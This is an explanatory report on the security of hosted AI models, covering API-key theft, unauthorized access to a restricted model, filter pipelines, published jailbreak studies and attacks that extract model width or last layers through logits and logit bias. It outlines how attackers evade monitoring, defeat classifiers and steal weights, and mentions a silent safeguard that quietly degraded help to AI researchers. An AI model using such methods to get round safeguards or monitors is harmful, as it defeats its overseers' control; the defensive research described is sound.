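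Stronger identity checks at sign-up would not have prevented this, since the owners of the keys were genuine customers. The host has to notice a change in how an account is used, and the attacker made that harder by spreading the work across several accounts. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment, also used a victim's AI key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The victim pays for the computing, and the activity is logged under the victim's account. Anthropic says the keys in these cases came from its customers' systems and not from its own, so the security of a hosted model depends partly on how carefully thousands of other companies protect their keys.

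A stolen key normally gives access only to what its owner may use. A Russian-speaking criminal group obtained production keys by planting malicious instructions in an AI vendor's automated test environment, which caused it to disclose its credentials. The group then attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. Its stated aim was to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. It tried more than a dozen routes, and Anthropic says all of them failed.

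### Project Glasswing and a guessed address

Another group had already gained access to a restricted Anthropic model with much less effort. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and its restricted release through Project Glasswing. Testers had found that the model could find unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser and write working exploits for them. Anthropic wanted defenders to fix their software before attackers had a comparable tool. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* names 12 of the roughly 50 initial partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and Anthropic itself.

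However, one organisation can have many users. David Lindner, security chief of the software company Contrast Security, estimated that thousands of people across these companies probably had access. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), for *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, that a leak "was bound to happen".

Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) first reported the access on April 21. It relied on documents and a person familiar with the matter, who said that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access on the day of the announcement and had used the model regularly since. The group supported this account by giving Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration.

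The longer extract in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* explains how the unauthorized users got in. The group collected information about unreleased models, partly by using bots to search unsecured websites. They made "an educated guess" about the model's online location from the format Anthropic had used for other models, which had been exposed in a data breach at Mercor, a start-up that helps AI developers with training. But the person who spoke to Bloomberg also had permission to use Anthropic models and evaluation software, as a contract worker for a company that evaluated models for Anthropic.

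Knowing where the model was hosted helped the group, but the address would probably have been useless without the contractor's access. The published accounts do not explain exactly which check failed. A service that checked each account against a list of the models that account may use would have refused the contractor even at the correct address. If Anthropic had such a check, it did not stop this group. Hiding the address failed because it followed a pattern that other people knew. Anthropic could have published the address safely if the permissions behind it had been narrow enough.

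Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had found no evidence that the access extended beyond that environment or affected its own systems. This is probably the same incident as the contractor access that the company later traced to an API key obtained through a flaw, since the month, the model and the role of contractors all match. The later account does not mention a guessed address, so the exact sequence of events is uncertain.

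The group reportedly avoided cybersecurity prompts and asked for harmless things such as simple websites, so that Anthropic would not notice them. Monitoring for dangerous requests will not catch intruders who avoid making them, so a host also has to check whether each user is authorized to use the model. This check is simpler, but it requires an accurate list of who should have access.

The Mythos incident shows that a restricted release can fail on its first day through a supplier, and that the host may learn of it from a journalist. It does not establish Lindner's inference that if a random online forum could reach Mythos, China must have done so already. The forum had help from a contractor with valid access, and nothing in the reporting suggests that a state was involved.

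### The withdrawal of June 2026

Anthropic released two versions of a newer model on June 9, 2026: Claude Fable 5 for the public and the less restricted Claude Mythos 5 for a small number of Glasswing partners. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday, June 12, the company received a directive from the US Commerce Department. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either version inside or outside the United States.

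The directive took effect immediately. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it disabled both versions for everyone. A payment card or network address may indicate a customer's location but not their nationality. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported the shutdown at 12:25 a.m., so Anthropic had withdrawn the models from the public within about seven hours of receiving the letter. Older Claude models stayed available.

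No publisher of open weights could have recalled its model this way. But a recall affects only future use. People keep any code the model has already written for them and still know about any flaws it helped them find.

The shutdown was also less complete than it first appeared, because some of the roughly 200 organisations with access to the older Mythos Preview kept it. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) names Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos among them, while ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lost access. The article attributes the difference to the terms of the export rule, not the merits of the users. In *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (Axios, 2026), Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's security chief, says that Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview could build fully autonomous attacks but Fable could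 not. The order therefore removed Fable, the safer public version, from everybody, while some organisations kept the more dangerous Mythos Preview.

The letter did not explain the government's concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable, and later identified the source as a report by researchers at Amazon. The researchers had prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, it wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the outcome, but the comparison is relevant because a jailbreak matters most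 if it unlocks something that an attacker could not get elsewhere.

Outside experts largely agreed with the company. On June 14 Stamos and other security leaders published an open letter asking the government to lift the order. According to Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, more than 100 people signed it, including some from Adobe and Nvidia. The signers wrote that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Their main practical objection, as SC Media quoted it, was that "while defenders are bound by policy, attackers are not". Companies that had been using Fable to check their own code lost access that Friday, but the order didn't affect criminals using downloaded models.

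There was a case for caution, but it depends on whether the jailbreak exposed an ability to break into secure systems, and the available evidence suggests that it did not. The same Associated Press article reported that an Anthropic model had found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems. The day before the order, Senator Mark Warner had told a hearing that the model broke into almost all of them within hours. If officials believed that a jailbreak might give the public something close to that ability, a temporary shutdown could seem reasonable while they investigated. Private hosting makes that choice easier, because the host can restore a model as readily as it removes it.

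Some observers doubted that security was the only motive. In February President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company sought to exclude autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance from a Pentagon contract. In March the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, could not tell whether the June order was an attack on Anthropic specifically or an extreme form of national security policy. The security researcher Peter Girnus was more critical of the company, arguing that it had advertised its product as a munition and that the government had believed it.

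Four members of Congress, two from each party, questioned the legal process in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter to the Commerce Secretary. They wrote that the department appeared to have used an "is informed" notice, by which it tells a particular company that it now needs a licence, in this case to transfer the models to foreign persons anywhere in the world. They asked whether the department had first invited Anthropic to fix the problem voluntarily, what evidence it had relied on, and who could decide to restore access. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law, with clear rules and a technical basis.

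The government approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on June 26 and lifted the controls on both versions on June 30. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Fable returned to users worldwide on July 1, almost 19 days after the shutdown. Customers who reached it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait for Anthropic to re-enable it on each platform.

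Fable came back with a new filter, which Anthropic says blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. The company could apply it to every user at once, but this also exposed every user to more frequent interruptions of harmless coding and debugging than the previous filter caused. When the new filter blocks a request, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead.

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that, besides restricting Anthropic's models, the government had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. When only one company holds a model's weights, a government can cut off everyone else by persuading or compelling that company. A security team that cannot tolerate an outage of several weeks therefore needs a fallback, and another hosted model may be subject to the same kind of order. Nobody can remotely switch off an open-weight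 model running on the team's own hardware, though it may be less capable.

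## Whether secrecy makes safeguards harder to defeat

Bans act on whole accounts, and recalls act on whole models. To stop a single harmful request, a host puts a series of checks around the model and usually keeps some of their details private. The checks clearly make misuse harder, but it is less clear whether hiding those details adds much.

### The pipeline around the model

A typical pipeline has four layers. A classifier (a smaller model trained to sort text into categories) reads the request and can block it. The main model may then refuse, because its developer trained it to. Another classifier reads the reply as the model writes it and can cut it off. Later, software and staff review the logs for misuse that got through.

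Only the refusal training is in the weights. The filters and the log review depend on hosting, so a stolen or downloaded copy comes without them. A customer who gets a hosted model to stop refusing has bypassed only one layer of safeguards. After a researcher reported getting past Claude Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic replied that its filters are separate from the model, so overcoming the model's refusals does not disable them, according to SecurityWeek.

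Hosting also lets a developer review logs with less compute. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic has Claude assess each conversation right after replying. The model has already processed the text, so the assessment needs only a short instruction and a few tokens of output. On Fable 5, it caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless conversations. At that rate, 10 million harmless conversations would produce 100,000 false alarms, too many for people to read, so the model also gives each case a priority score. Since June 2026, the method has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods missed.

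Extra layers help most when they fail on different inputs. If three filters each miss one attack in ten, one attack in a thousand gets past all three when their misses are unrelated, but one in ten does when they all miss the same attacks. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested a stack of seven safeguards and found that their failures were not independent, largely because some harmful requests are hard for every safeguard to stop. On nearly every adversarial prompt, four of the seven passed on the reply that the unprotected model would have given. A host therefore cannot work out how strong its pipeline is by testing each safeguard separately and has to attack the whole pipeline.

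### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published unusually detailed measurements of its filters. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the original two filters, one for requests and one for replies. The company writes a "constitution", a plain-language description of permitted and forbidden content, and uses it to generate training examples. It can cover a new threat by revising the constitution and retraining the filters.

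The main test is whether red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it) can find a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most harmful questions in a field. Zhou and colleagues report that red-teamers found none in more than 3,000 hours against a prototype. A later version, which was not the one attacked in those hours, was practical enough for real traffic and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%.

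*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two weaknesses in the original design. An attacker could scatter a harmful request through harmless material, or have the model disguise its reply so that it looked innocent to a filter that had not seen the request. Such attacks also made the model less useful. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a test of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under another. The difference between the two suggested that attackers could find methods that reduced accuracy less.

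The team replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the request. This worked better but used more compute, so they put a filter that needed less in front of it. In the final version, that filter is a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of the model's activations. The model has already computed these, so the probe adds almost no compute, but only someone who runs the model can use one. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and the system combined their scores. Their errors were also more independent of each other than those of two ordinary classifiers.

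| System tested by Cunningham and colleagues | Computing cost (original pair = 100) | High-risk flaws found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pair of filters | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifier | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

An attack counted as a high-risk flaw if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the final version, and none found an attack that got answers this detailed to all eight questions.

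The compute savings are large and clear, but the robustness ranking is less certain. At the two-stage system's rate, red-teamers would have found about 1.7 flaws in 198,000 attempts, so finding one is consistent with no improvement. The bounty programme also missed some flaws. Experts outside it, using automated tools and a lot of effort, found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system.

The low refusal rate applies to one set of topics on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic made the filters on Fable 5 much stricter. When a reporter for Understanding AI asked "What is protein?", the service switched to a weaker model (*Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*).

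### What attackers lose when they cannot see inside

An attacker who has the weights can calculate how to change a prompt to make a refusal less likely. An attacker who only has API access has to guess, and the host can log each guess.

*Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a paper from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), tested an automated attack whose only feedback was whether the filter had blocked each input. The attack found universal jailbreaks for both Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and the input filter on OpenAI's GPT-5. It took about 660,000 queries and $330 against Anthropic's filter, and about 800,000 queries and $210 against OpenAI's. On harmful biology questions not used to develop the attack, answers earned on average 68% of the available marks for technical detail in Anthropic's case, with some additional prompting, and 75.6% in OpenAI's. UK AISI told both companies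 before publishing, and both developed specific countermeasures.

Secrecy made the attack long but not expensive. The skill it required was a bigger obstacle. Developing the attack took months, and a researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with the institute's help.

The length of an attack matters only if the host is monitoring for it. UK AISI used accounts that the companies had exempted from bans, and it says repeated flags would probably get an ordinary account banned. If a host banned each account after 100 blocked requests, and half of the 660,000 queries were blocked, the attacker would need 3,300 accounts. Hiding the filter forces the attacker to send many requests that get blocked, but the host has to link those requests across accounts, which a filter that examines one exchange at a time cannot do. UK AISI therefore recommends monitoring for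 suspicious patterns across traffic.

Newer models need this kind of monitoring too. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* estimates that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons has a 1.4% chance of succeeding with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance with Google's Gemini 4 Neon, both tested in November 2026. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success against Astra after about 50 tries. Real attempts are not independent, and one success is much less than a universal jailbreak. But a host that lets people try indefinitely still loses much of the benefit of safeguards that rarely fail.

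A host can also hide which layer blocked a request. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) built a pipeline of filters that cut the success rate of existing attacks to 0% on a set of catastrophic requests. They then attacked its layers in stages and succeeded 71% of the time without seeing inside any of them. They assumed the attacker could tell which layer blocked each request, so giving the same vague refusal every time should make the attack harder.

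Hiding safeguards would also leave honest users less informed. The system card for Anthropic's Fable 5, quoted in *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, disclosed a safeguard that silently made the model less effective at helping to develop frontier language models. Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Customers objected that they could no longer tell whether a poor answer was the model's best effort. Within days Anthropic decided to make the safeguard visible, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff" in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). An explicit refusal is easier to justify, even if it doesn't identify the layer responsible, because the user at least knows that the request was blocked.

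### Practising on open models

Attackers who cannot see inside a hosted model can develop attacks on one they can download. In 2023, Zou and colleagues used the gradients of open models to find strings of text that made those models comply with harmful requests, then tried the strings on closed models. They reported that the strings worked 86.6% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 46.9% of the time on GPT-4.

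Those models are long obsolete, and Anthropic designed its 2025 output filter to catch this type of attack among others. But in September 2026, CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* described jailbreaks found on small open-weight models that still worked on frontier systems. Transferred attacks can also get past filters. McKenzie and colleagues' attack succeeded 33% of the time even when they developed it without any access to the target pipeline.

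The attacker could send queries to the pipeline in the 71% case but not in the 33% case, and could not see inside it in either. The difference between the two figures therefore does not measure the value of keeping a design secret. A company that sells access to the public has to let people send queries, so 71% is the more relevant figure for a hosted service.

Defences that look strong in their designers' tests often fail when someone attacks them specifically. One team covered in Zhou and colleagues' survey broke all twelve defences it tried, most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. Some of the team's attacks used gradients, which customers of a hosted model do not have, but it also used random search and human red-teamers, neither of which requires access to the model's internals. Zhou and colleagues recommend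 giving testers full knowledge of a defence, since a defence that survives such a test does not need to stay secret.

*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), by the head of UK AISI's red team, puts open-weight models at about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. But closed models usually differ in more than secrecy, since their hosts can add filters, read the logs and ban accounts. The comparison therefore shows that hosting helps, but not how much of the benefit comes from hiding the design.

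A better comparison holds secrecy roughly constant. FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four closed models and estimated the cost of finding a jailbreak that worked on more than three quarters of harmful requests in a field. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that this cost was under $300 for both Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attack that worked on Grok in every field cost $58. FAR.AI found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the technical report, describes that figure as a statistical lower bound based on 1,000 random combinations of known techniques. A skilled attacker might do better, and for some models, searches with expert guidance found about ten times as many jailbreaks. All four companies kept their weights private, so the difference in cost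 must come mostly from the quality of the safeguards.

The better systems now take longer to break, which also suggests that engineering makes safeguards harder to defeat. Davies reported that the time needed to break some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months, although the institute's team eventually broke every system it tested. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that the team had needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

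### Whether secrecy keeps defenders out too

In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park accept that hiding a system can help. If a company builds the best defences it can and keeps them secret, an attacker has to work out the design before looking for flaws in it. But they object to relying on secrecy. A flaw exists whether or not anyone has published it, so a company that hides its system may only be delaying an attack while feeling safer than it is. Secrecy also means fewer well-meaning people look for flaws, and it stops companies from learning from each other's mistakes.

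The longer version of the paper cites the security expert Bruce Schneier's warning that open code is safer only if people study it and developers fix what they find. Flaws in AI safeguards are harder to fix than flaws in most software. A programmer can often correct the faulty line of code, but a classifier has no such line, and retraining it to block one attack may make it refuse more harmless requests. Publishing a working jailbreak could therefore help attackers for longer than publishing an ordinary software bug.

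That is a good reason to keep new attacks confidential for a while, but a weaker reason to hide the defences. On Anthropic's draft scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks, a method that is already public gets the maximum score for discoverability, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can get zero. Yet Anthropic published the scale with a detailed list of what Fable 5's filters should and should not block, and invited researchers to report ways round them. UK AISI similarly described its attack publicly but withheld the code, the working prompts and parts of the algorithm.

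Private testing can provide some of the same scrutiny. American and British government testers found several flaws in Anthropic's filters before the public knew of them. The company patched some, but one universal jailbreak led it to restructure the system. This worked without full publication, but only because Anthropic let the testers in. Uninvited researchers have to attack the service from outside, where their experiments look much like misuse, so they may lose their accounts.

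### Fine-tuning through an API

Some hosts let customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own examples) but keep the resulting weights private. A law firm might fine-tune a model to write in its house style.

The same service can weaken refusals. Zhou and colleagues describe an experiment in which fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10 harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, removed its safeguards. The attackers didn't need to know the weights or how OpenAI had trained them, so secrecy offered no protection. Fine-tuning on harmless examples also made the model less safe, so a customer can weaken the safeguards unintentionally.

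Hosts respond by screening the training examples. This catches obviously harmful material, but another study in the survey encoded its examples so that they passed the screening. A developer can also train the original model to withstand later harmful training. The survey includes one such method, Vaccine, but its designers did not test it on a commercial service or against attackers who adapted to it.

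A host still runs the model after a customer fine-tunes it, so the host can test the new version before allowing its use and put the same separate filters around it. Fine-tuning cannot alter a filter outside the weights, but it may change the activations that a probe reads, so the host would have to check the probe again. There is little public evidence on how well companies do this. Only three of the 120 studies in the survey cover attacks by customers through fine-tuning.

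### Secrets a host can replace

Some of a pipeline's secrets are easy to change. The threshold at which a filter blocks a request is a single number that a host can adjust for every user at once. Anthropic sets its thresholds to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin, and made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A jailbreak that gets slightly past the filter may then reach only harmless material. The company can also narrow the margin later. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut the number of biology questions diverted to a weaker model by about 85%.

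Replacing a filter takes longer but is still practical. Anthropic trained a new one for Fable 5 in under three weeks during the June shutdown. An attacker who had learned the old filter's exact behaviour would have had to check which of their methods still worked.

A pipeline's design is much harder to replace than its thresholds or filter versions. Changing the thresholds would not have fixed the original pair of Constitutional Classifiers, because neither filter saw the request and reply together. Anthropic had to build a different system, and it has since published how that system works, including the weights it gives to the two scores. Since designs tend to leak, a host should test its pipeline as if outsiders already knew how it worked. It can still keep thresholds and current filter versions private, because it can change them after a leak.

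Updating a filter protects against an automated attack only temporarily. UK AISI describes its attack method as a general algorithm rather than a single flaw that a company can patch. An attacker could run it again on the updated filter, perhaps for a few hundred dollars, but would have to send hundreds of thousands more requests through a service whose host now knows what to look for.

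## What the interface reveals about a hidden model

A host can also lose its secrets without anyone defeating a safeguard. Each reply from a hosted model reveals something about the system through its wording, its timing and the probabilities that come with it. Researchers have used such clues to measure a model's size, copy its last layer, identify the model behind an unnamed product, learn what other people asked and recover hidden instructions. None of these methods recovers a whole frontier model. Some threaten customers' privacy, and others expose little more than trade secrets.

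### Counting a model's dimensions

A language model finishes its work on each token with a simple calculation. It has by then condensed the prompt into a list of *d* numbers, the vector *h*, where *d* is the model's width or hidden dimension. It multiplies *h* by a fixed matrix *W*, which has one row for each item in the vocabulary, and gets one score (a logit) per item:

*z* = *Wh*

The vocabulary is much larger than the width. In Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, *W* has 128,256 rows but only 8,192 columns. Every list of scores is a weighted sum of those columns, so all the lists lie in the same 8,192-dimensional space.

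A toy model shows how this gives the width away. Suppose the vocabulary has five items, the width is two, and the rows of *W* are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1), (2, 1) and (1, −1). Three prompts might produce these results:

| Internal vector *h* (hidden) | Scores *z* |
|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (1, 2, 3, 4, −1) |
| (3, 1) | (3, 1, 4, 7, 2) |
| (5, 5) | (5, 5, 10, 15, 0) |

The third list of scores is twice the first plus the second. A customer can discover this from the scores without knowing *W* or *h*. The first two lists are independent, since neither is a multiple of the other, but every later list is a combination of them. The customer counts two independent lists and concludes that the width is two.

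APIs return log-probabilities instead of raw scores, which raises the count from *d* to *d* + 1. To make the probabilities add up to one, the software subtracts the same number from every score in a list. In the example, it subtracts about 4.44 from the first list, 7.07 from the second and 15.01 from the third. The third list of raw scores equals twice the first plus the second, but the subtracted amounts do not follow this pattern. After the subtraction, the third list differs from twice the first plus the second by about 0.96 in every position, so all three lists are independent.

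The customer can undo this by subtracting each list's average from every entry in it, which cancels any number the software subtracted from the whole list. The lists become (−0.8, 0.2, 1.2, 2.2, −2.8), (−0.4, −2.4, 0.6, 3.6, −1.4) and (−2, −2, 3, 8, −7). The third is again twice the first plus the second, and the count returns to two. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta applied this correction to commercial models in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024).

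Computers round their numbers, so a later list is never an exact combination of earlier ones. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues therefore calculated singular values, which measure how far the lists extend in each independent direction, and looked for a sudden drop. For an open model with a width of 2,048, the drop came at almost exactly the 2,048th value, once they had collected slightly more than 2,048 lists. For five of six open models, they found the width to within one. The exception was GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768 but uses only 757 directions at its usual precision.

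### Copying the last layer

No commercial API returned the whole list of scores, but OpenAI's returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens. It also let customers add a number to any token's score. This feature, called logit bias, has ordinary uses such as blocking certain words.

Carlini and colleagues combined the two features by adding a large bias to four unlikely tokens, which pushed them into the top five beside the token that the model would normally have chosen. They then compared the five log-probabilities and subtracted the bias to find how far each of the four scores was from the top one. Repeating this with other tokens gave them the remaining scores. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes about 25,000 requests per prompt this way, but someone who wants only the model's width can use a smaller set of tokens, as long as it has more than *d* tokens.

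With enough complete lists, the same calculation that reveals the width also reconstructs *W*, the model's last layer. OpenAI gave the team permission to try this on its production models:

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of copying the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
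| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct. It asked the team not to publish the two GPT-3.5 figures, but Finlayson and colleagues had independently collected nearly 6,000 lists from another version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Their count came out between 4,600 and 4,650, but they guessed that the true width was 4,096, because developers traditionally choose powers of two and corrupted replies can only raise the count. Carlini's team says in a blog post, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, that it discovered the method in 2020, before either paper, so anyone else who noticed the flaw could have used it for years.

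The last layer is a small part of a large model, and in Llama 3 70B it would contain about 1.05 billion of the 70 billion weights, or 1.5%. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to the layer before it, because the method depends on the last step being a plain multiplication and the earlier layers are not linear. The attacker also doesn't recover the last layer exactly, but gets *W* multiplied by an unknown *d* × *d* matrix.

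*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) tested a way to remove much of that uncertainty. Most models rescale their internal vectors to a standard length just before the last step, which places them on a sphere. Multiplying by *W* stretches the sphere into a many-dimensional ellipse, whose shape and orientation reveal more about *W*. The method worked on a model with a million parameters. The requests alone would have cost about $150,000 at 2025 prices for GPT-3.5 Turbo and over $16 million for a model with 70 billion parameters. Fitting the ellipse for the 70-billion-parameter model would also have taken thousands of years.

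A competitor would therefore learn something about the developer's design from these attacks, but could not run the model. Carlini and colleagues found no immediate practical use for the stolen layer, though they thought it might help with other attacks. Finlayson and colleagues doubted that the leak would help a competitor improve its own model, and argued that customers could use it to detect changes to the model they are served. If a model's scores change but still lie in the same space, the host has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. If the space itself changes, the host has probably retrained the whole model. Finlayson and colleagues distinguished successive training stages of a small open model this way, but did not report detecting an unannounced update by a company.

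### What restricted interfaces still reveal

OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs after Carlini's team warned them. Removing logit bias is the simplest fix, but it takes away one way for customers to control what the model writes. Carlini and colleagues suggested replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens, which would preserve some of its uses. They also suggested letting customers use logit bias or log-probabilities but not both in one request. This would make the attack about ten times as expensive but would not stop it, because a customer who sees only the chosen token can raise another token's bias until the model chooses that one instead. The smallest bias that achieves this equals the gap between the two tokens' scores. The team's best version of this search took 3.7 requests per score.

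Companies have since restricted both features, though accounts differ on how far. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) reports that major models no longer accept the specific requests used in the 2024 attack. In October 2025, Finlayson and colleagues wrote that OpenAI still allowed logit bias and was the only major company still offering log-probabilities, which it did for a handful of models. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) says that most companies have removed logit bias and now reveal only the log-probability of the token the model outputs.

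Ellis and colleagues showed that even this single number can reveal a model's width. They use prompts that mix scripts, emoji, Braille and mathematical symbols, and they raise the temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common. Both steps spread the model's predictions thinly over its vocabulary, so repeating one prompt produces thousands of different tokens, each with its log-probability. They do this for thousands of prompts, keep a set of prompts and tokens in which every token appeared under every prompt, and count the dimensions as before.

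They estimate the number of layers from response times. With very long prompts and very short replies, the time a model takes is roughly

*T* = *βLℓ²d* + *α*

where *L* is the number of layers, *ℓ* is the length of the prompt, and *β* and *α* are constants that the team fitted to open models. Once the attacker has an estimate of *d* and has timed prompts of several lengths, *L* is the only unknown. Width and depth together give a rough parameter count.

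On 32 open models, the width estimates were off by 23% on average. Four were exact and 12 were within 10%. For models with at least 3 billion parameters, the estimates of depth and parameter count were off by about 50% on average, even given the true width. For smaller models, they were often off by more than 100%. The largest model had 30 billion parameters, and the team ran the models on its own equipment, so the estimates could be much less accurate for a commercial service with unknown hardware.

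The attack is also expensive. It typically used about 400 billion tokens per model, 12 to 190 times as many as the 2024 method would need. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, that would cost $400,000. At the largest setting, with 20,000 prompts and a million samples of each, an attacker sending 1,000 requests a second would need about 230 days. A host that monitored its traffic would probably notice billions of requests made of emoji and Braille. The restrictions have therefore worked reasonably well, because they make the attack much more expensive and its results less accurate.

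Some estimates of a model's size need no numerical output. Ellis and colleagues describe a method by Li (2026) that tests a model on obscure facts. A model has to store such facts in its weights, so larger models tend to know more of them, and comparing the model's score with those of open models of known size gives an estimate. A host could prevent this only by making its model answer fewer questions correctly.

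In *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, Chen and Gong (2026) found a subtler leak in services that return only the chosen token but still allow logit bias. It reveals the number that is lost when software converts scores into probabilities. For example, two tokens with scores of 30 and 28 have the same probabilities as they would with scores of 29.875 and 27.875, because each pair differs by two. The attacker adds 2 to the first token's score and very slightly more than 4 to the second's. In exact arithmetic, the second token should then win by a tiny margin in both cases.

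A computer stores such numbers with gaps between them, and the gaps double in size at 32. In the first case, both totals reach 32, where the margin between them is too small to store, so they tie and the first token wins if the software favours it in ties. In the second case, the totals stay just below 32, where the gaps are small enough to preserve a margin, so the second token wins. The chosen token therefore reveals which pair of scores the model produced.

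Chen and Gong can recover two original scores exactly in at most 52 requests if they can add enough bias and know the range of the scores. An extended version worked on all 128 test prompts for a small Qwen model in each of three widely used serving programs. They also copied the last layer of a tiny model with 512 vocabulary items and a width of 64. The method requires the model's scores to stay the same when the attacker repeats a prompt, which may not happen on a busy commercial service. The serving software can also easily block the method by subtracting the highest score from every score before it adds the bias. Both pairs of scores then become 0 and −2, so the attacker can't distinguish them. In the team's tests, this change did not affect which tokens the model chose.

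A host that wants to keep returning scores can add random noise to them, but this has a larger drawback, because enough noise to hinder copying can also change the model's answers. *Caliber* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to choose the amount of noise for accounts that a host suspects of copying its model. A host willing to lose a tenth of a model's accuracy would reduce Qwen2.5-7B from 71.6% to about 64% on a standard multiple-choice test. That loss may be acceptable for a suspected thief, but not for a customer the host has flagged by mistake. An attacker can reduce the noise by repeating a request and averaging the results, but needs 100 repetitions to cut its variance to a hundredth. The host can defeat exact repetition by always using the same noise for the same input, which forces the attacker to find many near-identical inputs.

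A host can also make a model look wider than it is. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small appear to have a width of 1,024 instead of 768 by adding random extra dimensions that barely affected its predictions.

These measures mainly protect trade secrets. There is little evidence that knowing a model's width or copying its last layer makes the model easier to misuse. But a host that removes log-probabilities for everyone also takes away one of the few grey-box features outside evaluators have, so protecting its design this way makes it harder for them to test the model's safety.

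### Identifying a model from its answers

Many products do not name the model they use, and asking the model is unreliable. In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 27% of 41 commercial models named the wrong developer.

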